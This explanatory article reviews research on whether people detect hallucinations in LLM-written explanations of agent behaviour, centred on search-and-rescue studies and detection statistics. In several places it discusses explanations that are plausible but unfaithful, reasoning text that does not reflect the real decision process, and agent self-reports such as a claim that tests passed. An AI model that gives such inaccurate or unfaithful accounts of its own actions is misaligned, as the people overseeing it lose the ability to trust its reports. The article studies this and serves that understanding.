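# Why people miss hallucinations in AI explanations, and how they come to hold false beliefs about what an agent does

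## What is a hallucinated explanation of an agent's behaviour?

A hallucinated explanation of an agent's behaviour is an account of what the agent did, or why, that presents something false or unsupported as fact. Large language models write fluent explanations and sometimes invent parts of them. A person who relies on a hallucinated explanation may wrongly predict what the agent will do next or leave a mistake uncorrected.

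A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Examples include a delivery robot, a game-playing program, and an LLM with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action in each situation. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action *a* when the world is in state *s*. Often the policy is a deep neural network, and nobody can read the reason for an action from its weights. People who work alongside the agent still want an explanation, meaning a statement in ordinary language of why it acted as it did. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, favour this form because laypeople can follow it.

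A hallucination is content that an LLM presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material the model received. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined 800 question-and-answer pairs from real 2023 chats and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. Of the 251 cases, 157 contradicted facts about the world. One answer, for instance, denied that an object falling from 100 metres lands with the same energy it gained when lifted there. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request, and 9 contradicted their own context, as when the algebra in one answer became inconsistent halfway through. The models are three years old, so the rate is a poor guide to current systems, but the categories are still useful.

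Some researchers also say that an agent "hallucinates" when it *acts* on something unreal. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) applies the term to fictitious or erroneous operations in an agent's reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test suite for LLM agents, uses it for actions that conflict with the agent's instructions, its history or its current observations, such as repeating a step it has already completed. An agent can hallucinate in this sense and still report accurately what it did, or it can do the job properly and describe it wrongly.

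### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of an agent's behaviour has to match both the world the agent was in and the process that produced its choice. The process is much harder to see. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive reason that the model never used. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case, because the judge believes the model used that reason.

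Faithfulness is also different from giving a good argument, as Camburu points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020). An explanation may give an excellent reason for what an agent did, but it is unfaithful if the policy did not use that reason. Someone who wants to predict what a robot will do next needs to know the reasons its policy actually uses, good or bad.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) observes, but people's approval doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that the way developers train LLMs makes the models' self-explanations plausible by default. If that is right, readers should expect false explanations to sound convincing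 too.

### One move, two motives

A simulated search-and-rescue task used by Zhang and colleagues shows how these errors arise. Two agents, an engineer and a medic, move around a map of 20 rooms in a 4-by-5 grid. The engineer can remove rubble, which may hide a victim, and the medic can rescue victims once they are in the open. Each agent perceives only the room it is in, but the two share what they have found. Rubble does not block the way, but the LLM treated it as an obstacle, so the researchers had to correct this in the prompt.

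The researchers gave the agents different policies. An agent following "Search" visits every unexplored room before it deals with any rubble or victims, while one following "Rescue" deals with them as soon as it finds them. In one example, the engineer is in room (1, 0), in the northernmost row, and moves one room east. Both policies produce that move, but they differ on the next one.

Suppose the surroundings are as follows (the details are invented). Room (2, 0), which the engineer is about to enter, contains rubble that the medic found earlier. Beyond it lies room (3, 0), the nearest unexplored room. Room (2, 1), to the south of (2, 0), is explored and empty. The engineer follows Search, so its next move will be east again, past the rubble. Four short accounts of the first move would lead a reader to expect quite different things:

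| Account of the move east | Error | Next move a reader would expect |
|---|---|---|
| "The engineer is looking for unexplored rooms, and room (3, 0) is the nearest." | None | East into (3, 0), which is correct |
| "The engineer is looking for unexplored rooms. Room (3, 0) has been explored, but room (2, 1) has not." | False fact about the map | South into (2, 1) |
| "The engineer is going to room (2, 0) to clear the rubble there." | False motive | Stay in (2, 0) and remove the rubble |
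| "The engineer moved into room (2, 0), which contains rubble." | Misleading omission | Stay in (2, 0) and remove the rubble |

A reader who can see the map can spot the false fact at once. The false motive is harder to spot because its only claim about the map is true, it fits the move, and clearing rubble is a sensible thing for an engineer to do. Only the engineer's later behaviour shows that the motive is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4, one of the LLMs that wrote explanations in the study, also tended to assume Rescue in ambiguous states.

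The researchers made the same point to their human participants, using the medic as an example. The sample explanation was that the medic was going west to rescue a victim in the next room, but its later moves showed it walking past the victim. The researchers asked participants to mark both incorrect information and wrong reasoning when they could see an agent's later moves, but not to mark reasoning when they had to predict the next move and so could not see it. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), likewise counted "factually wrong" statements separately from "incorrect assumptions".

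The omission in the last row is not strictly a hallucination, because every statement in the explanation is true. But it leads to the same wrong expectation as the false motive, and a careful reader has no false statement to mark. In that earlier paper, the LLM explained a medic's move by pointing to an unexplored room nearby and did not mention a victim in another room. The LLM raised the possibility that the medic had not considered the victim only when a user asked about the victim, and the user had to know about the victim already to ask.

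An explanation can also be true but unsupported. An LLM that sees only the map and the single move east has no grounds for naming either motive. If it writes "Search" and happens to be right, the reader gets a true belief by luck, and the same guess will give them a false one when the engineer follows Rescue.

### Who is giving the account, and how to check it

In the engineer's case, a separate LLM describes another agent from recorded states and actions, without access to the agent's policy. A reader needs the map as it stood at the time to check the facts, and later moves to check the motive, preferably from several situations in which the rival motives would lead to different actions. One successful prediction proves little, because a wrong motive can predict the right move for a while, just as both motives here predict the move east. Zhang and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees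 that such explanations match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful, since people get by with rough mental models of other people, pets and robots. That seems fair as long as the rough model correctly predicts what the agent does next, which it doesn't for the engineer at the fork.

An agent built on an LLM can also give a self-report, its own statement of what it did, why, or with what result. For example, a coding agent might report that it ran the tests and that all of them passed. A reader can check this against the record of the commands and their output. *MIRAGE-Bench* lists what such a record contains for a typical LLM agent: the task instructions, the sequence of past actions with the feedback on each, and the agent's current observations, such as the contents of a web page or a file. A long record takes time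 to read, but a reader can use it to check what the agent did and with what result. The reader can't use it to check why the agent acted, because a log can show that the agent deleted a file after reading an error message without showing that the message was the reason.

Reasoning text is the step-by-step text that some models write before they answer or act. It may not show how the model made its decision, because a model can write a sensible chain of steps and reach its answer on other grounds. Readers can't tell whether this has happened by reading the text more closely. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adopts the principle, from earlier work, that testers must intervene systematically and not rely on their impression of an explanation. For example, they might change a detail that the text cites as decisive and see whether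 the answer changes, or give the model only the cited evidence and see whether it reaches the same answer. An ordinary user sees one answer and one block of text, without the results of any such test.

Such tests aren't conclusive either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats every test of faithfulness as a proxy, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Different proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. The simulated engineer is useful here because the researchers wrote its policy, so they know why it acts as it does.

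### How researchers measure detection

To test whether people notice hallucinations, researchers show them a set of texts, some of which contain hallucinations, and ask them to flag those. The hit rate is the share of texts with hallucinations that a reader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of texts without hallucinations that the reader flags. Both rates are needed to judge how well a reader detects hallucinations, because someone who flags every text has a perfect hit rate.

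In an invented example, 40 of 100 explanations contain a hallucination, and a reader flags 12 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60. The hit rate is 12/40, or 30%, and the false alarm rate is 18/60, also 30%. The reader was equally likely to flag an explanation whether or not it contained a hallucination, so the flags show no ability to tell the two kinds apart. Flagging 30 of the 100 explanations at random would also catch 12 hallucinated ones on average, because 40% of the explanations contain a hallucination.

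The percentage of correct judgements doesn't show this. The reader judged 12 hallucinated texts and 42 sound ones correctly, 54 in all. That is slightly more than a coin toss would get right, but fewer than the 60 they would have got right by never flagging anything.

Now compare a second reader, equally invented, who also raises 30 flags but puts 24 on hallucinated texts and 6 on sound ones. The hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate 10%. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates what the two readers share from what divides them. It converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a normal curve in standard deviations, and combines the two scores:

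- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Both readers are similarly reluctant to flag explanations, with a bias of about 0.5, but the first has a sensitivity of 0 and the second about 1.5. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose this framework for people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The distinction between bias and sensitivity matters in practice because a warning that makes people more suspicious may raise both their hits and their false alarms without making them better at telling good explanations from bad.

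All of this assumes that somebody knows which 40 texts are hallucinated. Researchers therefore distinguish a *present* hallucination, which is in the text, from a *perceived* one, which a reader believes is there. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between the two among their 29 participants. Labels of present hallucinations are also human judgements, unless the experimenters inserted the errors or know the agent's policy. Three trained annotators who marked the same 200 chats for Ren and colleagues reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

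### Noticing, minding and acting

A flag records only whether a reader noticed an error, or thought they did. An early study, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), found that hallucinations made no significant difference to which explanations people preferred. The paper suggested that either participants missed the false content or it did not make the explanations seem less helpful to them. Preference ratings cannot distinguish these possibilities, but interviews can help. In interviews after the 2025 study, some participants acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but said they had liked it as much as the alternative, or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

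People can report only the hallucinations they noticed, so asking about their past experience misses the rest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of users, 68% reported having met hallucinations. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". More than half of those who reported hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign, which would not expose a well-written falsehood.

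Researchers call acting on a wrong output overreliance. This differs from missing an error, because a person can miss one and never act on it, or suspect one and go ahead anyway because checking takes too long. Researchers therefore measure overreliance by looking at decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes cases where a person's own first decision differed from the AI's recommendation, and counts how often the person switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It calls accepting correct advice a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice a "false alarm". A high false alarm rate in that paper therefore means overreliance, whereas in a detection study it means that the reader distrusts too many sound explanations.

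## Could people spot hallucinations in the search-and-rescue studies?

Participants in the search-and-rescue studies showed no clear ability to spot hallucinations, but the only direct test was too small to rule out that they could do so fairly well. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues asked people which explanations of the engineer's and medic's moves they found helpful, without asking them to look for errors. In 2025 the team warned 29 people that explanations could be wrong and asked them to mark any errors. Their marks were not significantly related to the hallucinations, and the researchers concluded that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations.

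Both studies compared the same four kinds of explanation:

- Path: an LLM writes the explanation from a chain of simple rules that imitates the agent's policy.
- State: an LLM writes it from a sample of situations and the agent's action in each.
- Template: a program puts the Path rules into fixed sentences, without an LLM.
- Human: an expert on the task writes it.

The researchers expected Human explanations to do best and Template explanations to do worst.

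### What people preferred in 2023

The main 2023 study had 40 participants, who gave 1,106 answers, or about 28 each. Every question showed a move, the map at that moment, the map as it looked later, and two explanations. Participants chose the explanation that better helped them understand the agent, or said the two were equally helpful. They preferred Path to both State and Template, and did not prefer Human to Path. Zhang and colleagues had already found the same results for Path against Template and Human in a shorter version of the work, with 32 participants and 320 answers.

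Half of the State explanations contained a hallucinated fact or piece of reasoning. If people notice and mind such errors, Path should win by more against the State explanations with hallucinations than against those without. The researchers found no significant difference.

Participants were in a good position to catch errors, because the later map could expose a false motive. But nobody asked them to look for errors. Their preferences alone can't show that laypeople struggle to identify hallucinated facts, although the preprint's introduction cites the studies as evidence of this.

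The LLM produced the hallucinations unprompted, so the explanations with and without them probably differed in other ways too, such as the move they described or the strategy they named. A cleaner experiment would give some people an accurate explanation and others the same text with one false detail. The 1,106 answers also came from only 40 people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 1,106 independent answers would.

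### An assumption shared by people and the LLM

Some State explanations named the wrong strategy. The researchers looked for this error in ambiguous situations like the engineer's move east in the earlier example. (The 2023 preprint calls the two strategies "Explore" and "Exploit".) They took 20 explanations for each combination of strategy and input, and checked by hand whether each named the right strategy:

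| What the LLM received | Right when the agent followed Rescue | Right when the agent followed Search |
|---|---|---|
| Rules imitating the policy (Path) | 90% | 90% |
| Sampled situations and actions (State) | 60% | 0% |
| No information about the policy | 70% | 0% |

Without the rules, the LLM tended to explain the agent's behavior as Rescue, so it looked fairly competent when the agent was following that policy. The researchers also tried a third policy, "Fixed", in which the agent follows a set route and ignores rubble, victims and unexplored rooms. The LLM identified this pattern in 80% of Path explanations, 5% of State explanations and none of those written without information about the policy.

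People seem to have made the same assumption. In a second 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues gave 10 participants a series of moves with explanations and let them question the LLM for five minutes. Participants asked for clarification, what-if answers or a shorter response. Across 40 responses, they found the chat helpful when the agent followed Search, but not when it followed Rescue. The researchers thought participants had expected Rescue and needed help only when the agent did something else.

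That is plausible, but it rests on ten people and on ratings of a chat window. Asking participants, before they read anything, which strategy they expected would have been more direct. The shorter version reported the same pattern with only five people and 20 responses, and Zhang and colleagues described its results as exploratory. That version also calls Search the "sub-optimal" policy. Participants may simply have expected the agent to do the sensible thing in a rescue task and help any victim it found.

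The prompt may have contributed to the LLM's assumption. It contained three worked examples, one for each policy, with explanations by a human expert who did not know which policy the agent was following. The appendix to the 2025 study includes the example used for State explanations and labels it as Search. In it, the engineer moves north, which brings it closer both to some rubble and to three unexplored rooms. The expert explained that the engineer was probably heading for the nearest rubble. If the label is right, the prompt gave the LLM an example of a Search agent described as a Rescue agent. The 0% in the table might then be partly due to imitation, as well as to the LLM's own expectations. It would also mean that the human expert made the same assumption as the LLM.

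Errors are harder to catch when they match what the reader already expects. If the LLM wrongly describes a Search agent as heading for rubble, a reader who expected that has no reason to check.

### Predicting the next move in 2025

The 2025 study tested understanding more directly. The 29 participants, mostly university students, each worked through eight cases, four for each of two tasks. A slide tutorial warned them that explanations might contain incorrect facts or wrong reasoning, and gave examples.

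In the prediction task, participants watched an animation of the agent's moves so far, without knowing its strategy, and predicted the next move. They then read an explanation, marked any incorrect information and predicted again. In the comparison task, they could also see the agent's later moves. They read two explanations, marked errors in each and used a five-point scale to rate which was more helpful.

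Participants predicted significantly better with Path explanations than with State explanations, Template explanations or no explanation. The researchers report the improvement as odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. In a hypothetical case where 30% of predictions are correct without an explanation, the odds are 0.43. An odds ratio of 14.15 would raise them to 6.1, or 86% correct.

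The main text and the appendix attach the same three numbers to different comparisons:

| Path compared with | Odds ratio, main text | Odds ratio, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| State | 14.15 | 18.14 |
| Template | 18.14 | 4.01 |
| No explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |

The main text identifies the comparisons only by hypothesis number. The appendix names each comparison beside its result, so it may be more reliable, but a few lines earlier it also lists the hypotheses in the same order as the main text. It is unclear from the paper alone which version is correct.

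The labelling mix-up affects how harmful State explanations appear. Dividing one ratio by another gives a rough comparison between State and no explanation, assuming the underlying statistical models are comparable. Under the main text's labelling, the odds of a correct prediction were about 3.5 times higher with no explanation than with a State explanation, so State explanations did serious harm. Under the appendix's labelling, the odds were only about 1.3 times higher, so State explanations were merely useless. Path explanations led to much better predictions than State explanations under both labellings.

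Participants always predicted without an explanation before predicting with one, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same case again.

Path and Human explanations did not differ significantly (p = 0.455), but the test used only 16 cases, those in which a participant was right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. Significance would have required a split of at least 13 to 3, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

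### Preferences changed between the studies

The 2025 preferences differ from the 2023 ones in two of the three comparisons. The effect size *r* below runs from −1 to 1, and positive values favour Path:

| Comparison | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path and State | Path preferred | No significant preference (*r* = 0.06) |
| Path and Template | Path preferred | Path preferred (*r* = 0.71) |
| Path and Human | No preference for Human | Human preferred (*r* = −0.41) |

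Several changes could explain the difference in preferences. The 2025 participants had to look for errors before rating the explanations, used a five-point scale, and gave far fewer answers, so the tests used only 81, 81 and 74 comparisons. The smaller sample might explain the missing preference for Path over State, but it can't explain the new preference for Human explanations.

In 2025, people predicted much better with Path than with State but did not clearly prefer it, so asking users which they preferred would not have revealed the large difference in usefulness. Preference and usefulness don't always differ in this way. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared LLM-written summaries of how an agent generally behaves with video clips of the agent. People preferred the summaries and were at least as good at identifying agents with them. But an expert evaluation had found no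 significant hallucinations in those summaries, so participants had few errors to overlook.

### How much the detection test can show

The researchers combined the marks from both tasks and tested whether participants were more likely to mark an explanation when it contained a hallucination. The regression gave a coefficient of 0.482 (standard error 0.942, p = 0.609). This corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.62, where 1 would mean no detection.

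The p-value is easy to misread. If participants had no ability to detect hallucinations, a study like this would still produce an estimate at least this far from 1 about 61% of the time. So the data give no good reason to believe in detection. They don't give a good reason to disbelieve in it either, as the 95% confidence interval makes clear:

exp(0.482 ± 1.96 × 0.942) ≈ 0.26 to 10.3

These odds ratios are easier to judge as hit rates. Suppose that participants wrongly marked 20% of the sound explanations (an invented figure). The share of hallucinated explanations they caught would then be:

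| Odds ratio | Hit rate, if the false alarm rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.26 (lower end) | 6% |
| 1 (no detection) | 20% |
| 1.62 (estimate) | 29% |
| 10.3 (upper end) | 72% |

A reader with 72% hits and 20% false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4, nearly as good as the better of the two invented readers in the previous section. The study's results are therefore consistent with people being unable to detect hallucinations or being fairly good at it. They are evidence against near-perfect detection, because 90% hits with 10% false alarms would mean an odds ratio of 81.

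The researchers wrote that participants "were unable to detect hallucinated information", but this test can't support so strong a claim. Their advice that developers should prevent hallucinations and not depend on users to catch them still holds, because even at the upper end, readers in this example would miss more than a quarter of the hallucinations.

A study with roughly nine times as much data could have supported the stronger claim. With the same estimate of 1.62, lowering the upper end of the interval to 3 would require a standard error of about 0.31, a third of the actual one, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. If the regression treated several marks from one participant as independent, the true interval is wider than 0.26 to 10.3.

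Combining the two tasks may also have hidden some of the participants' ability to spot hallucinations. Participants had to mark wrong reasoning in the comparison task, where they could see the agent's later moves, but not in the prediction task. If the researchers' list of present hallucinations included wrong reasoning, participants who followed the instructions in the prediction task would count as having missed it. If the list covered only false facts, participants who correctly marked wrong reasoning in the comparison task would count as having raised false alarms. Either would pull the odds ratio towards 1.

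Participants raised some false alarms. The researchers state that the Template explanations contained no hallucinations, yet they also report how preferences changed when participants perceived hallucinations in them. These explanations are wordy lists of rules about which rooms contain what, and participants may have marked them as hallucinated because they seemed illogical. The paper does not report overall hit and false alarm rates, which would have shown whether participants missed most errors or marked explanations almost at random.

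The researchers acknowledge that most participants were university students, who may not represent people in general. For this reason, they drew no strong conclusions from the finding that age and English proficiency significantly affected some of the results.

### Missing errors or not minding them

In both 2023 and 2025 the researchers left open whether people miss hallucinations or don't mind them.

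The detection test is the main evidence for the first, though it has the weaknesses described above. The 2025 interviews support the second, because some participants excused a State explanation that did not fit the agent's strategy. The researchers took this to mean that people accept explanations too readily.

These participants had noticed that something was wrong. They were asked whether the explanation helped them understand this agent, but they seem to have judged whether it was a reasonable account of *some* agent. The paper does not report how many people made such comments, and the comments concern a wrong strategy, not a false statement about the map. Readers might overlook some errors, such as a wrong room number, and notice but forgive others, such as a wrong strategy.

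The ratings are harder to interpret. When participants compared Path with State, marking an error in either explanation had no significant effect on their preference. When they compared Path with Template, marking an error in the Path explanation reduced their preference for Path, but so did marking an error in the Template explanation. If people mind the errors they notice, marking an error in Template should have increased their preference for Path. Perhaps participants who marked many errors also used the rating scale differently.

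One result weakly suggests that some people noticed actual hallucinations and disliked them. Participants comparing Path with Template liked the Path explanation less when it contained a hallucination (odds ratio 0.35, p = 0.037). This was the only significant result among eight tests of how actual hallucinations affected preferences or predictions. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 34% of the time.

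### Why a hallucination may not spoil a prediction

Hallucinations also had no significant effect on how well participants predicted the next move. In four comparisons, each pairing Path with one of the alternatives, the odds ratios for hallucinations ranged from 0.61 to 1.57. These estimates are imprecise too. For Path and State, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 1.7, so hallucinations could have done considerable harm or none. The kind of explanation had a large effect, with the odds of a correct prediction at least 14 times higher for Path than for State.

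The engineer's move east shows how both can be true. Suppose an explanation says, "The engineer is looking for unexplored rooms, and room (3, 0) is the nearest. There is a victim in room (0, 4)." The victim is a hallucination, but a reader who believes the explanation will still correctly predict that the engineer goes east again, because a Search agent ignores victims until it has explored every room. If the explanation instead says that the engineer is going to clear the rubble in room (2, 0), it may describe the map correctly, but the reader will wrongly expect the engineer to stop there.

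The LLM showed the same pattern when the researchers asked it to predict the agent's next action from the explanation it had just written. In ambiguous situations with State explanations, it was right 80% of the time when the agent followed Rescue and 5% when the agent followed Search. With Path explanations, those figures were 85% and 90%. The researchers found no significant correlation between how often its explanations contained hallucinations and how often its predictions were right. When they gave the LLM no information about the policy, it sometimes hallucinated less than with State information because it made more cautious claims, but its explanations were also often less accurate.

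Zhang and colleagues designed the environment to include these ambiguous situations, where a wrong strategy leads to a wrong prediction almost by definition. The large odds ratios therefore probably overstate how much a wrong strategy would hurt predictions in a task where rival strategies usually lead to the same next step.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation was right. When the agent followed the Fixed route, the LLM predicted 65% of its next moves from State explanations but never gave the right reason for them. The LLM could work out the likely move without knowing why the agent made it, because the agent was going back and forth between north and south and could not go further north from the northernmost row.

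In all four comparisons, participants who believed they had found a hallucination in an explanation tended to predict worse afterwards, with odds ratios from 0.18 to 0.67. Only the comparison of Path with Human reached significance (odds ratio 0.18, p < 0.001), and the same Path answers appear in all four, so these aren't four separate findings. The researchers state that the Human explanations contained no hallucinations, so any that participants marked there were false alarms. These participants may have predicted worse because they rejected a good explanation and lost its help. People who had already misunderstood the agent may also have been more likely both to find the explanation wrong and to predict badly.

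### Would newer models make the same errors?

The strategy results came from GPT-4, which is now old, and newer models may make fewer or different mistakes. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested three newer models on the kinds of fact needed to explain an agent's behaviour. The questions included which action is best in a situation, which of two situations is safer, and whether the goal is still within reach. They compared the LLMs' answers with exact answers from model checking, which uses a complete mathematical description of the environment.

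Across seven small environments, Qwen3.5 answered an average of 85% of the test questions correctly, Gemma 4 31B 70% and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 43%, while random answers scored 51%. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on a river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%. Gross and Spieker chose difficult questions, so these results don't measure how often ordinary explanations are wrong, and they caution that the results may not apply to proprietary models. They tested no human readers, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the remaining errors.

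Better scores on this test also don't mean that a model has stopped assuming Rescue, because Gross and Spieker graded the answers against the best behaviour in each environment, not against what a particular agent was trying to do. An LLM could correctly predict what a good rescuer would do next and still be wrong about an engineer that follows Search.

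## How well do people spot hallucinations in other tasks?

In other tasks, people tell hallucinated text from sound text better than chance but still miss many errors. How many they miss depends largely on what they can compare the text with. In one recent experiment, people caught nearly nine in ten false descriptions of a picture they had just seen. In another, people reviewing everyday plans named only about a third of the errors, even though the requirements for each plan were on the screen. Physicians and radiologists also do worse when an AI gives them wrong advice.

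### Checking text against a picture or a list

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 people, mostly students, a picture for six seconds and then a one-sentence description, one word at a time. Participants said whether the description matched the picture. Each judged 120 descriptions generated by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can process images. Half contained a hallucination, such as an object that was not in the picture or a wrong number of objects.

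Participants judged 84.3% of the sentences correctly. They caught 91% of the errors about relations between objects, 89% of those about which objects were present, and 86% of those about attributes such as number or state. Weighting these figures by how often each type occurred gives a hit rate of about 88%. Since half of the sentences were sound, the overall score implies that participants got only about 80% of the sound ones right:

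(88% + 80%) / 2 = 84%

The false alarm rate was therefore about 20%. Combined with the hit rate, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 and an odds ratio of about 31. The 2025 search-and-rescue results were compatible with odds ratios up to about 10, so the people in this experiment did clearly better.

They also had an easier task. The researchers asked them to check every sentence, the picture was fresh in their minds, and each sentence made a short claim about something visible. The researchers had also picked sentences that were clearly wrong. A hit rate of 88% is probably close to the best readers can do, and most people read AI text under worse conditions.

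Zhu and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes. Within about 300 milliseconds, false words produced a stronger response than correct words when participants caught the hallucination, but not when they missed it. The researchers concluded that the missed errors never triggered the usual process of checking a fact, which would mean that participants failed to notice these errors rather than noticing and forgiving them. But each participant missed only about seven of the 60 hallucinations, so the recordings of misses are few and noisy.

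People did much worse in an experiment that was closer to ordinary use. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 online participants three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision came with three requirements, such as installation within a week. An LLM assistant then recommended a plan of about 200 words. One of the three plans met all its requirements, and the other two each broke one, for example by allowing two weeks for the installation. The researchers told participants to evaluate the plans against the requirements, which stayed on the screen, but never mentioned errors.

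Participants could accept the plan or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant. Half of the participants had first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant about their preferences. They named the planted error in 30% of the flawed plans, compared with 38% for the other half, but the difference was not significant. Participants in both groups reported a nonexistent error in only about 1% of plans.

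The marks on paragraphs are a looser measure, because participants could also mark a paragraph that simply didn't suit their taste:

| | Flawed paragraphs marked | Sound paragraphs marked | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifying questions | 43% | 19% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Clarifying questions | 34% | 12% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns come from applying the earlier formulas to the reported percentages. After answering questions, people asked for fewer changes of every kind, but they were about as good at telling flawed paragraphs from sound ones. Some marks on sound paragraphs reflect preferences rather than mistakes, so true sensitivity was probably higher in both groups.

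Without clarifying questions, the marks correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.2. This is well inside the interval from the search-and-rescue study, so participants there may have been about as good at spotting errors.

At the end, Zheng and colleagues revealed the planted errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them. Participants said they had noticed the specific error in 45% of cases and had suspected a problem in another 23%. They had left the flawed paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of those where they had only suspected a problem. Some may have exaggerated what they had noticed once they knew the answer, but if their reports are roughly right, people rarely asked for a correction when they only had a vague suspicion.

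Human review can remove most errors in some kinds of text. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. A clinician reviewing a note can compare it with what the patient said. But these were speech-recognition errors, which often leave a sentence that makes no sense. LLM errors usually read smoothly, so the same reviewer might catch fewer of them.

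### Errors that take a search to find

Readers can find some errors in a plan by checking it against a list of requirements on the same page, but they have to open a source to find others. Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds in a pilot study with 21 people, each of whom saw one plan that broke a requirement and one that contradicted a linked source. Six found the broken requirement, and only one found the factual error.

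These numbers are small, but because of them the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment. The hit rates of 30% and 38% in that experiment are therefore for what was probably the easier kind of error to spot. Participants opened at least one source for 46% of plans, or 37% if they had answered clarifying questions. Many would not have seen a contradiction with a source if there had been one.

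Readers do better when someone puts the sources in front of them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of nine LLM answers to general questions. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate):

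| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Even without search results, people rated genuine answers higher than hallucinated ones, but the gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations was only 0.32 points. It grew to 0.62 when the researchers supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Supplied results and people's own searches lowered the ratings of hallucinated answers by similar amounts, but only people's own searches also raised the ratings of genuine answers.

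Minor hallucinations still scored above the midpoint of the scale in all three groups, even though about 91% of the searches turned up at least one correct answer. People may have skimmed the results, or they may have seen the discrepancy and thought it too small to matter. Average ratings don't show which happened, or how often people spotted the hallucinations. An average of 3.4 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that some people rejected the answer while others believed it completely.

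People who said in a short questionnaire that they enjoy demanding thinking gave lower ratings to answers with major hallucinations. They were no better at spotting minor ones, yet they were more confident in all their ratings. Effort seems to help people spot errors that are already fairly visible.

How researchers obtain the errors they show people may also affect the results. Nahar and colleagues prompted LLMs to write false answers. In the work on real chats described earlier, Ren and colleagues argue that hallucinations produced on request inevitably differ from those that arise in normal use. The errors in the picture experiment were not requested, but Zhu and colleagues selected clear examples. Neither study shows how often people catch the errors they meet in normal use, which may be easier or harder to spot.

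### Does expertise protect people?

Expertise partly protects people against hallucinations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

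Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If these averages cover all six cases, the effect on the three cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large, because both groups received sound advice on the other three.

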